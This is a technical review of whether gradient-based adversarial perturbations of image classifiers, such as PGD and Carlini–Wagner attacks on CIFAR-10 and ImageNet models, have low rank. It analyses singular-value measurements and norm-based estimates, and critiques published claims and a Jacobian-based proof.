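# Low-Rank Structure in Gradient-Based Adversarial Perturbations of Image Classifiers

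## What are adversarial perturbations, and what does it mean for one to have low rank?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that causes a classifier to misclassify it. The classifier is typically a neural network that computes a score for each class from the pixel values and outputs the class with the highest score. Someone who knows how each pixel affects the scores can compute a faint pattern and add it to the image, changing the output while the image looks the same or nearly the same to a person.

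Write x for the image, y for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, an array of pixel changes with the same shape as x. A loss function L measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, so the attacker wants L to be large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast the attack as a constrained maximisation, and most later work follows them. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the usual form is:

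maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1 in every pixel.

The number ε, the attacker's budget, is the largest perturbation size allowed, and the norm ‖·‖ defines how size is measured. The ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, limits the total change, so the attacker can still change a few pixels a lot. The ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value, limits each pixel separately. Some attacks instead look for the smallest δ that changes the classifier's answer. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) calls the size of that δ the robustness radius of the image.

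Papers on this topic often use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes and colour images of 32×32 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and its images are usually 224×224 when they reach the classifier. A colour image and its perturbation each have three channels (red, green and blue), and each channel is a matrix of numbers. A matrix's rank cannot exceed the length of its shorter side, so full rank is 32 for a CIFAR-10 channel and 224 for an ImageNet channel of that size.

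On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allow an ℓ∞ change of up to 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, or 8/255 on a 0–1 scale. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, which *Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024), a central paper on rank, uses. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget but has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

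### Projected gradient descent

The loss of a neural network is a bumpy function of δ, and no practical method guarantees its true maximum. Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs towards a local one. It starts from δ = 0 or from a random point within the budget, and in each round it computes the gradient g, which records how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. It then takes a step of size α that raises the loss and projects the result back into the allowed set. (The name says descent because the method comes from minimisation; the attacker goes uphill.)

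The norm of the budget determines the form of the step. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, give the standard rules for both cases:

- For an ℓ2 budget, replace δ by δ + α·g/‖g‖₂. If the new δ is longer than ε, multiply it by ε/‖δ‖₂.
- For an ℓ∞ budget, replace δ by δ + α·sign(g). Then cut every entry back to the range from −ε to ε.

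Among all steps v of norm at most α, both methods choose the one that maximises the sum of the products vᵢgᵢ, which is the gain predicted from the gradient g. Under ℓ2 the best v points along g. Under ℓ∞ the limit applies to each pixel separately, so the best v changes every pixel by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. For two pixels with gradient (3, −4) and α = 0.1, the ℓ2 step is (0.06, −0.08) and the ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1). The ℓ∞ step discards all information about which pixel matters more. Normalising the ℓ2 step also helps in practice, because gradients at unperturbed images are typically too small to make useful progress.

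The perturbed image x + δ must also be a valid image, so clipping moves any pixel below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit. With an ℓ∞ budget, the budget and the valid pixel range combine into one interval per pixel for δ, from max(−ε, −x) to min(ε, 1 − x), and clipping to one range and then the other, in either order, gives the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ2 budget, Liang and colleagues prove that rescaling δ and then clipping always produces an allowed perturbation, though generally not the nearest one. Clipping never moves an entry of δ away from zero, so it cannot push the ℓ2 norm over budget. It can change the rank of δ, however, because it acts on each pixel separately.

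The number of steps varies widely. For CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues train with 50 steps of size 0.05 inside an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and with 40 steps of size 0.003 inside an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, while Savostianova and colleagues use 10 steps. Strong attacks may need thousands of iterations to accurately estimate a model's robustness, according to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025).

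PGD can return many different perturbations for the same image. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, but the maxima lay far apart, at angles close to 90° from one another. The measured rank of a PGD perturbation therefore describes one solution out of many, and it may depend on the starting point, the step rule and the number of steps.

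### Access, robust accuracy and adversarial training

PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the model's gradients, and therefore access to its internals. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and observe the outputs. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the model returns confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, where it returns only a label. Without gradients, the attacker has to estimate a good direction by trial, and each trial requires a query. A perturbation computed on one model may also fool another, so an attacker can run PGD on a substitute model and try the result on the target.

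Robust accuracy, the usual measure of a defence, is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. It depends on the attack as much as on the model, because a weak attack leaves it too high. Savostianova and colleagues use the same name for the share of images whose predicted class stays unchanged. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 images right, an attack leaves 50 of those right, and 8 of the 10 images it originally got wrong keep the same predicted class. Robust accuracy is then 50% by the usual definition and 58% by theirs. The difference has little effect on comparisons of two attacks on one model, but it can make comparisons with figures from other papers misleading.

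Adversarial training runs an attack, usually PGD, on each batch of training images and then adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as a min-max problem, in which the weights minimise the loss that the perturbation maximises. Their 2017 CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The method is slow because each weight update requires several gradient computations on the images.

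Researchers study rank partly for practical reasons. Low-rank perturbations take less storage, and restricting perturbations to a few patterns gives a black-box attacker a smaller space to search. Researchers also study rank to learn what classifiers react to. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar, 2020) does this by using rank to distinguish the image features used by ordinary networks from those used by adversarially trained ones.

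### Singular modes of a colour channel

Take one channel of δ, a matrix A with N rows and M columns. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes it as a sum,

A = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each term is a singular mode. The vector uᵢ holds N numbers, one per row of the image, and vᵢ holds M numbers, one per column. The mode's value at a pixel is the product of the row's number, the column's number and the singular value σᵢ. All the vectors have length 1, the u's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v's. The singular values are positive and ordered from largest to smallest, and the number of them, r, is the rank. Within one mode every row is a multiple of the same row, so stripes and checks have low rank. A diagonal line has high rank because each of its rows differs from all the others.

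Truncation to the top k modes means keeping only the first k terms. By the Eckart–Young theorem (Eckart–Young–Mirsky in its general form), no matrix of rank k or less is closer to A. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, state this for every norm that depends only on the singular values. In the ℓ2 sense, the error is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values left out. They also note that storing the truncated matrix takes k(N + M − k) numbers instead of NM. For a CIFAR-10 channel at rank 3, that is 183 numbers instead of 1,024.

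The theorem concerns only distance, so it can't predict whether a truncated perturbation will still fool the classifier. A truncation that keeps 95% of the squared norm may fail if the missing 5% was needed to change the prediction, and one that keeps 30% may succeed, so each has to be tested on the classifier. The theorem also applies to any matrix, which makes it easy to confuse truncating an image with truncating a perturbation. Jere and colleagues truncate whole images, channel by channel, which doesn't test the rank of an attack.

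### Three norms and several ranks

Three matrix norms can be read off the singular values. The spectral norm is the largest of them, σ₁. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and it equals the ℓ2 norm of the channel's pixel changes. The nuclear norm is their plain sum. For a matrix of rank r,

Frobenius ≤ nuclear ≤ √r × Frobenius.

The left half holds because squaring the sum of the singular values gives the sum of their squares plus nonnegative cross terms. The right half follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the r singular values and a list of r ones. Equality holds on the left when there is only one mode, and on the right when all r singular values are equal. At a fixed ℓ2 norm, then, the nuclear norm measures how widely an attack spreads over its modes. Colour images also need a convention for combining the three channels. Savostianova and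 colleagues average the channels' nuclear norms, and summing them instead gives a value three times as large.

Exact rank is poorly suited to computed perturbations because it is very sensitive to small changes, as *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) points out. Even slight rounding error can turn a rank-1 matrix into one of full rank. Numerical rank counts only the singular values above a stated threshold. Effective rank, defined here as the squared ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm, needs no threshold and ranges from 1 to r by the inequality above. *Recovering Network Structure from Aggregated Relational Data using Penalized Regression* (2020), a statistics paper, defines it the same way.

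Three 4×4 perturbations illustrate these quantities. The first has vertical stripes, with every row equal to (1, −1, 1, −1). Its sixteen squared entries sum to 16, so its Frobenius norm is 4, and because all its rows are the same, it has one mode, with singular value 4. The second has 2 in each main diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere. Its squared entries also sum to 16, but it has four modes, each with singular value 2. The third is the striped perturbation with its singular value lowered to 3.985 and three modes added, each with singular value 0.2, which keeps the Frobenius norm at 4.

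| | Stripes | Diagonal | Stripes with faint noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.985, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Frobenius (ℓ2) norm | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spectral norm | 4 | 2 | 3.985 |
| Nuclear norm | 4 | 8 | 4.585 |
| Exact rank | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Numerical rank, threshold 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 4 | 1.31 |

Truncated to one mode, the diagonal pattern keeps a quarter of its squared norm, while the noisy stripes keep more than 99%. Although these two patterns have the same exact rank, the noisy stripes have an effective rank close to that of the clean stripes, which they visually resemble.

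The diagonal has a larger peak than the stripes (2 against 1), but an ℓ∞ budget does not rule out high rank. The matrix with rows (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms as the stripes, yet its singular values are 2, 2, 2 and 2. Neither of the usual budgets determines the rank, so we need measurements or an argument about gradients to tell whether PGD perturbations have low rank.

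A reported rank is hard to interpret without knowing how it was defined. *DUNE* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs from face-swapping software, estimates that plain PGD perturbations on 256×256 face images have a median rank of 11 per channel, out of a possible 256, but the retained modes hold only about 27–28% of the squared norm. The terms also vary between papers. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) gives "numerical rank" as another name for the stable rank, which is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm. *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025) takes "effective rank" from Roy and Vetterli, whose 2007 measure quantifies the disorder of the singular values.

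### One perturbation or many

"Adversarial perturbations are low-rank" can mean three things. It can mean that the norm of a single perturbation is concentrated in a few modes, which the effective rank measures. It can mean that a few modes are enough to fool a model, which can be tested by limiting the number of modes an attack uses, as the low-rank version of PGD does. Or it can mean that many perturbations, each flattened into a vector of pixel changes, lie in the same low-dimensional subspace.

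This last property is independent of the rank of any single channel. The diagonal pattern above has rank 4, but it and its multiples span only one dimension of the 16-dimensional space of 4×4 images. A perturbation that changes a single pixel has rank 1, but the sixteen such perturbations, one for each pixel, span the whole space.

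## Do measurements show that PGD perturbations have low rank?

PGD perturbations are more concentrated in a few singular modes than random noise of the same size, but the available measurements do not show that they have low rank. Savostianova and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both conclude that the perturbations have low rank, mainly from how an attack changes the image's singular values. Those changes are weak evidence about the rank of the perturbation itself. Other published figures, some of which were collected for different purposes, allow a more direct estimate.

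### The two claims

Savostianova and colleagues ran PGD on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 5,000 from ImageNet. Their targets were an ordinarily trained network for each dataset and several adversarially trained ones. They computed the singular values of each image before and after the attack and plotted the average relative change. With X for one colour channel of the image and δ for the same channel of the perturbation, the relative change of the i-th singular value is

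|σᵢ(X + δ) − σᵢ(X)| / σᵢ(X).

PGD often noticeably changed only part of the spectrum, mainly the small singular values. Savostianova and colleagues inferred from this that the perturbations are approximately low-rank, which led them to design a fixed-rank version of PGD.

Liu and colleagues made the same kind of measurement on 1,000 randomly chosen images, with more varied attacks and models. Besides PGD, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. They attacked three ordinary ImageNet networks (ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a Vision Transformer), an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, and a ResNet-50 trained on CUB-200, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of birds in 200 categories. In their histograms of the relative changes, about 70% of the changes lay near zero on ImageNet and about 80% on CUB-200. They interpret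 this to mean that an attack acts on a small subset of singular values and therefore occupies a few dominant directions. They also offer a theoretical argument based on the Jacobian, which does not depend on the histograms.

They observed in the plots that the changes clustered more tightly around zero for the adversarially trained network, and attributed this to its resistance along sensitive directions. They also concluded from the plots that attacks on CUB-200 have lower rank than attacks on ImageNet, reasoning that a network that only classifies birds relies on a narrower set of features.

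### Why large singular values barely move

Both sets of plots describe the singular values of X and X + δ. Neither shows the singular values of δ. Two standard results limit how far apart the spectra of X and X + δ can be. Weyl's bound covers each singular value separately:

|σᵢ(X + δ) − σᵢ(X)| ≤ spectral norm of δ.

Mirsky's bound covers all of them together:

Σᵢ (σᵢ(X + δ) − σᵢ(X))² ≤ (Frobenius norm of δ)².

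Both hold for a matrix δ of any rank. They imply that a small perturbation hardly changes an image's large singular values in relative terms.

Typical attacks can change a channel's largest singular value only slightly. The largest singular value of an N×N channel is at least N times the channel's mean brightness, so it is at least 16 for a CIFAR-10 channel with mean brightness 0.5. If an attacker uses the whole ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on that channel, Weyl's bound implies that the largest singular value changes by at most 0.5/16, or about 3%. For ImageNet, Savostianova and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, and the largest singular value of a channel with the same brightness is at least 112, so the change is at most about 0.2%.

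Mirsky's bound also limits how many singular values can change by a large amount. An ImageNet image has 672 singular values, 224 in each channel. With a budget of 0.25, the squared changes add up to at most 0.0625, so at most 25 singular values can change by 0.05 or more. The other 647, or 96%, must change by less than 0.05, which is less than 5% for any that started at 1 or above. A histogram of relative changes will therefore have a tall peak near zero whenever most of the image's singular values are large compared with the perturbation.

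At the lower end of the spectrum the opposite happens. For a small δ and well-separated singular values, the change is approximately

σᵢ(X + δ) − σᵢ(X) ≈ uᵢᵀδvᵢ,

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the column and row patterns of the image's i-th mode. Dividing by σᵢ(X) turns the same absolute change into a tiny relative change for a strong mode and a large one for a weak mode.

*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) described this pattern six years before Savostianova and colleagues and explained it with the same bounds. Kumar attacked a 28×28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and found large relative changes only from about the fifth singular value onwards. The first few singular values, which were much larger than the rest, barely changed.

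Kumar instead used the disturbed weak modes to detect attacked images. The detector adds up the squares of an image's smallest singular values and flags the image if the sum is unusually low or high compared with clean training images. With thresholds that wrongly flagged about 10% of clean images, it caught every attacked MNIST image at ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it caught between 78% and 90%, depending on the attack and its strength. It failed on single-step gradient attacks with a budget of 0.0001, which are too weak to change the sum noticeably.

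The missing comparison is with random noise of the same size. Random noise with an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 0.009. Because uᵢ and vᵢ have length 1, uᵢᵀδvᵢ also has a typical size of about 0.009 for every mode. That is 0.06% of a singular value of 16 and 18% of a singular value of 0.05. Noise with no low-rank structure therefore produces small relative changes in the largest singular values and large relative changes in the smallest.

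A convincing experiment would also add random noise of the same norm to the same images and plot both results together. Neither Savostianova and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report this control. Kumar compared attacked images only with clean ones, so the detection rates do not show whether harmless noise would also trigger the detector.

### Perturbations that mislead the measure

Perturbations of very different rank can change an image's singular values in almost the same way, which is a more basic problem than a missing control. For example, a 4×4 image with 0.8, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.005 on its main diagonal and zeros elsewhere has those four numbers as its singular values. The table compares three perturbations of this image, ignoring the clipping of pixel values.

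| | Diagonal | Uniform | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the image | add 0.0025 to each diagonal pixel | add 0.0025 to every pixel | rotate rows 1 and 2 by 0.18°, rows 3 and 4 by 2.9° |
| Rank of δ | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Effective rank of δ | 4 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Relative change of 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0 |
| Relative change of 0.2 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0 |
| Relative change of 0.05 | 5.0% | 5.2% | 0 |
| Relative change of 0.005 | 50% | 47% | 0 |

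The diagonal perturbation has the highest effective rank possible for a 4×4 matrix and the uniform one has the lowest, but their relative changes are nearly identical. For each perturbation, three of the four changes are about 5% or less, so a histogram would put 75% of them near zero, which is between the two shares that Liu and colleagues found.

A rank-one perturbation can move every singular value because its row and column patterns can overlap with every mode of the image. In the example, uᵢᵀδvᵢ equals 0.0025 for all four modes under the uniform perturbation, the same value as under the diagonal one. For any image, adding all the uᵢ in equal parts gives a column pattern, and adding all the vᵢ in equal parts gives a row pattern. The product of the two shifts every singular value by about the same amount.

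The rotation causes the opposite error. Multiplying the image X by a rotation matrix R, which blends rows of pixel values, changes the patterns uᵢ but leaves all the singular values the same. A relative-change plot would therefore be flat at zero, even though the perturbation δ = (R − I)X, where I is the identity matrix, has full rank when X and R − I are both invertible. Kumar noted that such a rotation preserves singular values, and argued from this that rotating an attacked image would not hide it from the detector.

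Comparisons between two histograms are also uncertain, because the relative change in singular values depends on both the image and the attack. A photograph with more fine detail has larger weak singular values, so the same perturbation changes them by a smaller percentage. ImageNet and CUB-200 contain different photographs, which could account for some or all of the gap between 70% and 80%. The comparison between ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks avoids this problem, but an attack whose patterns resemble the image's strongest modes causes small relative changes everywhere, because those modes have large singular values. Tighter clustering around zero may therefore reflect where the attack falls in the image's spectrum rather than a difference in rank.

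### Rebuilding attacks from the top fifth of their modes

Liu and colleagues also tested the perturbations themselves. They computed Carlini–Wagner attacks on 1,000 random images and rebuilt each perturbation from the top 20% of its singular values, about 45 modes for a 224×224 channel. The median ℓ2 norm was 2.27 for the original attacks and 2.44 for the rebuilt ones. They took these similar norms as further evidence of low rank.

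Truncation alone cannot produce this result. The squared ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is the sum of its squared singular values, and truncation removes terms from that sum. No truncated perturbation can therefore have a larger norm than the original, and the median over the same images cannot rise. Clipping pixels to the valid range cannot raise the norm either. Liu and colleagues do not describe any further step, but they most likely scaled each truncated perturbation up until it fooled the classifier again. In their black-box experiments, they score attacks by the smallest distortion that succeeds, which they find by binary search for attacks with a fixed budget.

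If they did rescale, the experiment mainly tests whether 45 modes are enough to fool the model. If we also assume that the classifier's scores change linearly near the image, the experiment gives an estimate of how the norm is distributed across the modes. Under this assumption, the smallest successful perturbation points along the gradient of the difference between two class scores. Let p be the share of its squared norm in the modes kept by truncation. Because the singular modes are perpendicular to one another, the truncated perturbation achieves a fraction p of the original change in scores, and the attacker has to multiply it by 1/p to reach the decision boundary. Truncation reduces the norm to √p times the original, so the rescaled perturbation has 1/√p times the original norm.

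The observed ratio is 2.44/2.27, or about 1.07, which gives p ≈ 0.87. On these assumptions, the top fifth of the modes hold about 87% of the squared norm of a typical Carlini–Wagner perturbation. For a large matrix of random noise, the top fifth hold about 54%, and a perturbation with that spectrum would have needed a norm of about 3.1 after truncation and rescaling. The experiment therefore suggests that the perturbations are much more concentrated than noise. However, this estimate comes from only two medians, and it concerns an attack that minimizes the perturbation's size. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget works differently because of its sign step.

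### Nuclear norms and effective rank

Savostianova and colleagues computed the nuclear norm of δ, a more direct measure of its spectrum, for PGD attacks on both datasets. Attacks on adversarially trained networks had smaller nuclear norms than attacks on ordinary networks.

Savostianova and colleagues treat this as a difference in attack size and conclude that PGD generates stronger attacks on ordinary models. But they gave all the attacks on a dataset the same ℓ2 norm, so the difference lies mainly in how that norm is distributed across singular values. PGD perturbations are more concentrated against adversarially trained models than against ordinary ones. This fits poorly with a general claim of low rank, because ordinary networks are the standard case. Savostianova and colleagues later write that their low-rank attack does better at an equal nuclear norm because full-rank PGD has to spread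 its nuclear norm "across many singular modes".

*Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2021) reports both the ℓ2 and nuclear norms for the same attacks, so we can estimate the effective rank. The paper introduces an attack with a nuclear-norm budget and includes PGD as a baseline. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 produced perturbations with a mean ℓ2 norm of 1.68 and a mean nuclear norm of 3.88.

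The calculation depends on how they combined the three colour channels. Their results are consistent with an average over channels, although their text defines the nuclear norm of a colour image as a sum. A channel's nuclear norm is never smaller than its Frobenius norm, so the sum over channels can't be smaller than the ℓ2 norm of the whole perturbation. But their own attack has a mean nuclear norm of 0.91 and a mean ℓ2 norm of 1.38. An average only has to be at least a third of the ℓ2 norm. The choice makes a large difference, because if 3.88 were a sum, the effective rank of the PGD perturbations would be about 1.8.

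If 3.88 is the average nuclear norm per channel and the three channels have equal norms, each channel has a Frobenius norm of 1.68/√3, or 0.97. The ratio of the nuclear norm to the Frobenius norm is then 3.88/0.97 = 4.0, and its square gives an effective rank of about 16 out of a possible 32.

The baseline for random noise comes from the quarter-circle law, which describes the singular values of a large square matrix of independent random entries. When the singular values are scaled so that their mean square is 1, they range from 0 to 2, and their histogram is a quarter circle, up to vertical scaling. Their mean is 8/(3π), or about 0.85. The effective rank of an N×N noise matrix is N times the square of that mean, or about 0.72N. For a 32×32 CIFAR-10 channel, this is about 23.

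The table shows the results of the same calculation for other attacks that Kazemi and colleagues measured. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of the full size ε along the sign of the gradient. The last row gives a theoretical value for a perturbation that randomly raises or lowers every pixel value by 8/255.

| Attack | Network | ℓ2 norm | Nuclear norm per channel | Effective rank (of 32) |
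|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | ResNet-18 | 1.68 | 3.88 | 16.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | ResNet-50 | 1.66 | 3.89 | 16.5 |
| FGSM | ResNet-18 | 1.73 | 4.04 | 16.4 |
| FGSM | ResNet-50 | 1.73 | 4.10 | 16.8 |
| Nuclear-norm attack, radius 1 | ResNet-18 | 1.38 | 0.91 | 1.3 |
| Random signs | none | 1.74 | 4.8 | 23 |

The estimates for PGD are well below the noise baseline and far above the value for an attack designed to favour low rank. The estimates for FGSM are almost the same, so the concentration is already present after one gradient step, and further steps add little to it.

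These figures are calculated from averages, but the assumptions behind them introduce little error. The ℓ∞ budget limits each channel's norm to about 1.004, so with a total norm of 1.68 no channel can fall below about 0.90, and the three must be nearly equal. Averaging over images before squaring makes the estimate slightly too low, if anything. A more serious limitation is that both networks are adversarially trained. The nuclear norms that Savostianova and colleagues measured suggest that PGD perturbations of ordinary networks are more spread out, so their effective rank may be closer to that of noise, though the two papers used different perturbation budgets.

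An effective rank of 16 is also consistent with several kinds of spectrum. The nuclear norm is sensitive to many faint modes, so a few strong modes with a long, weak tail can give the same value as 16 equal modes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the three strongest modes could hold up to 79% of the squared norm if the other 29 shared the rest equally. Telling these cases apart requires the singular values of δ themselves.

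### The spectrum of the perturbation itself

*DUNE* measured this for attacks on face-recognition networks. It perturbed photographs of 500 people with 100 steps of PGD, using normalised gradients and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and computed the singular values of each 256×256 channel of the result. It used the Gavish–Donoho threshold, a rule for separating a low-rank signal from random noise, to decide how many modes stand out. The rule keeps every mode whose singular value is more than about 2.86 times the median.

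In a large matrix of pure noise, no mode passes the rule, because the largest singular value is only about 2.5 times the median singular value. In the PGD perturbations, a median of 11 modes passed, and half of the 6,000 channel estimates lay between 9 and 13. PGD perturbations of these networks therefore contain a structured part of low rank.

That part holds a minority of the squared norm, although its share is nearly twice the roughly 15% that the top 11 modes would hold in a noise matrix of the same size. If the remaining 245 or so modes are distributed roughly as they would be in noise, the effective rank of a channel is about 170 out of 256, only a little below the 184 expected for pure noise. The same perturbations can thus have a numerical rank of 11 and an effective rank of about 170.

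The stronger modes were also smoother than the weaker ones, meaning that high spatial frequencies (rapid changes from pixel to pixel) made up less of them. Removing the top 11 modes left about 88% of the full perturbation's high-frequency energy. On a separate set of 500 portraits, high frequencies accounted for 52.6% of the total energy of PGD perturbations.

The weak modes contribute to the attack's success. The researchers truncated finished PGD perturbations to rank 11 and measured how often recognition networks not used in the attack failed to match the portrait to another photograph of the same person. Truncation reduced the failure rate from 86.1% to 46.8%, compared with 9% for unperturbed portraits.

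The drop has two possible causes, because truncation removed modes and also made the perturbations smaller. The image-quality measurements imply that the truncated perturbations kept only about 26% of their squared norm, or roughly half their ℓ2 norm, and the researchers did not scale them back up. Smaller perturbations would probably have done worse even with all their modes. When the researchers instead truncated to rank 11 after every step, so that later steps could make up for the loss, the failure rate was 85.5%, almost the same as for unrestricted PGD.

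## Does the mathematics of gradients force perturbations to have low rank?

The mathematics of gradients does not force perturbations to have low rank. Liu and colleagues present a proof that adversarial perturbations are low-rank, and most of its steps hold for a classifier that behaves linearly near the image. But the proof limits how many directions a gradient can take at one point, and even a single direction, viewed as an image, can have any rank.

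### The row-space argument

Let x be an image flattened into a vector of d pixel values, and let f(x) be the vector of C class scores. The Jacobian J(x) has one row per class. Row k is the gradient of the k-th score and has one entry for each of the d pixel values. For a small perturbation δ, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ.

Suppose the classifier correctly chooses class y, and let k be a rival class. Write m for the score gap f_y(x) − f_k(x), and w for the difference between the two gradients, J_k(x) − J_y(x). In the linear approximation, class k catches up with class y when wᵀδ ≥ m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality wᵀδ is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, so δ needs an ℓ2 norm of at least m/‖w‖. Only one perturbation succeeds at that norm:

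δ* = m w / ‖w‖².

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had derived the same formula and used it in an attack that linearises the network again at every step. Their attack chooses the rival class with the smallest m/‖w‖, whereas Liu and colleagues choose the one with the highest score. If one rival has a gap of 1 and a gradient difference of length 2, and another has a gap of 2 and a gradient difference of length 10, Liu and colleagues would choose the first, which is 0.5 away, although the second is only 0.2 away. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, ranked target classes by this ratio and fooled ImageNet classifiers on images where AutoAttack, a standard strong attack, had failed. In two of their examples, the successful targets had the 18th and 52nd highest scores. Liu and colleagues' δ* is therefore not always the smallest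 perturbation, but this does not affect the rest of their argument, because w is a difference of two rows of J whichever rival the attacker picks.

The perturbation δ* therefore lies in the row space of the Jacobian, the set of all weighted sums of its rows, which has dimension at most C. For PGD, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss as J(x + δ)ᵀv, where v holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the C scores, so this gradient is also a weighted sum of C rows. The limit is 10 dimensions out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 out of 150,528 for ImageNet. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the entries of v sum to zero, which lowers the limit to C − 1.

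Liu and colleagues conclude that δ* is "inherently low-rank". They propose that adversarial training could save memory by storing each N×M channel of a perturbation as the product of an N×r matrix and an r×M matrix, with r small.

### A one-dimensional space of full-rank images

That proposal is mistaken because the rank of the Jacobian is different from the rank of a perturbation. The Jacobian's rank is the number of its linearly independent rows, and each row is a whole image. An image can have full rank even though it and its multiples span only one dimension, as with the earlier 4×4 diagonal pattern. A perturbation can therefore lie in a small subspace and still have full rank.

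A two-class linear model gives a counterexample. Suppose the model takes 32×32 greyscale images and chooses class A when the pixels on the main diagonal sum to more than a threshold. The gradient of the score difference is then the identity matrix for every image, so the linear approximation is exact and the gradients span a single dimension. Yet the smallest perturbation that moves an image out of class A is −(m/32) times the identity matrix, where m is the amount by which the diagonal sum exceeds the threshold. This perturbation has 32 equal singular values, so its rank and effective rank are both 32, the highest possible.

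If the attacker stored this perturbation as a product of thin matrices, they would need a larger perturbation to fool the classifier. The best rank-3 version keeps 3/32 of the squared norm, and the attacker would have to scale it up to about 3.3 times the original norm to reach the decision boundary. The row-space result allows another kind of compression, in which C coefficients describe the perturbation. But rebuilding the perturbation from them requires all C gradient images, which means ten images on CIFAR-10.

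A nontrivial bound on matrix rank requires an extra assumption about the class gradients. If each had rank at most r in every channel, then w, the difference of two of them, would have rank at most 2r. A PGD gradient combines all C class gradients, so its rank would be bounded only by Cr. With 1,000 classes, that bound is 1,000 even for r = 1, but a 224×224 channel already has rank at most 224.

### PGD steps do not share one subspace

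PGD adds up gradients from different points, and the Jacobian changes from point to point. Liu and colleagues state that each step lies in a subspace of dimension at most C, the number of classes, but T steps can span up to TC dimensions. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ten steps could span 10,000 dimensions. Matrix ranks can also add up, so ten steps of rank 3 can produce a CIFAR-10 perturbation of rank 30. A random starting point also adds full-rank noise, which later steps need not remove.

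How much this matters depends on how fast the gradient turns. Melamed and colleagues measured this on two adversarially trained networks, one for CIFAR-100 (a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10) and one for ImageNet. They moved from each test image to the edge of the ℓ∞ budget in 100 equal parts and computed

‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖,

where N is the network's output and v the displacement so far. The ratio stayed very small in random directions. Along the gradient direction it changed little from one part to the next, but the small changes accumulated, and the total was larger. The average was nearly the same on both datasets, although ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many dimensions. Melamed and colleagues also prove that two-layer networks are almost linear in certain directions, assuming that the training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace and that the attack moves at right angles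 to it.

Successive gradients in these networks thus overlap heavily, and a PGD perturbation probably spans far fewer than TC dimensions. Ordinary networks may behave less regularly. Melamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which making networks more linear also made them more robust, and they take the success of multi-step attacks as evidence that standard classifiers are not entirely linear at this scale. Liu and colleagues warn, in describing their black-box attack, that gradients can be noisy and change sharply within a small region.

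### What the sign step does to rank

For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD steps along sign(g) instead of the gradient g. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation of a linear classifier has the same form, m·sign(w)/‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of w. A sign pattern usually lies outside the row space of the Jacobian, so the row-space argument does not apply.

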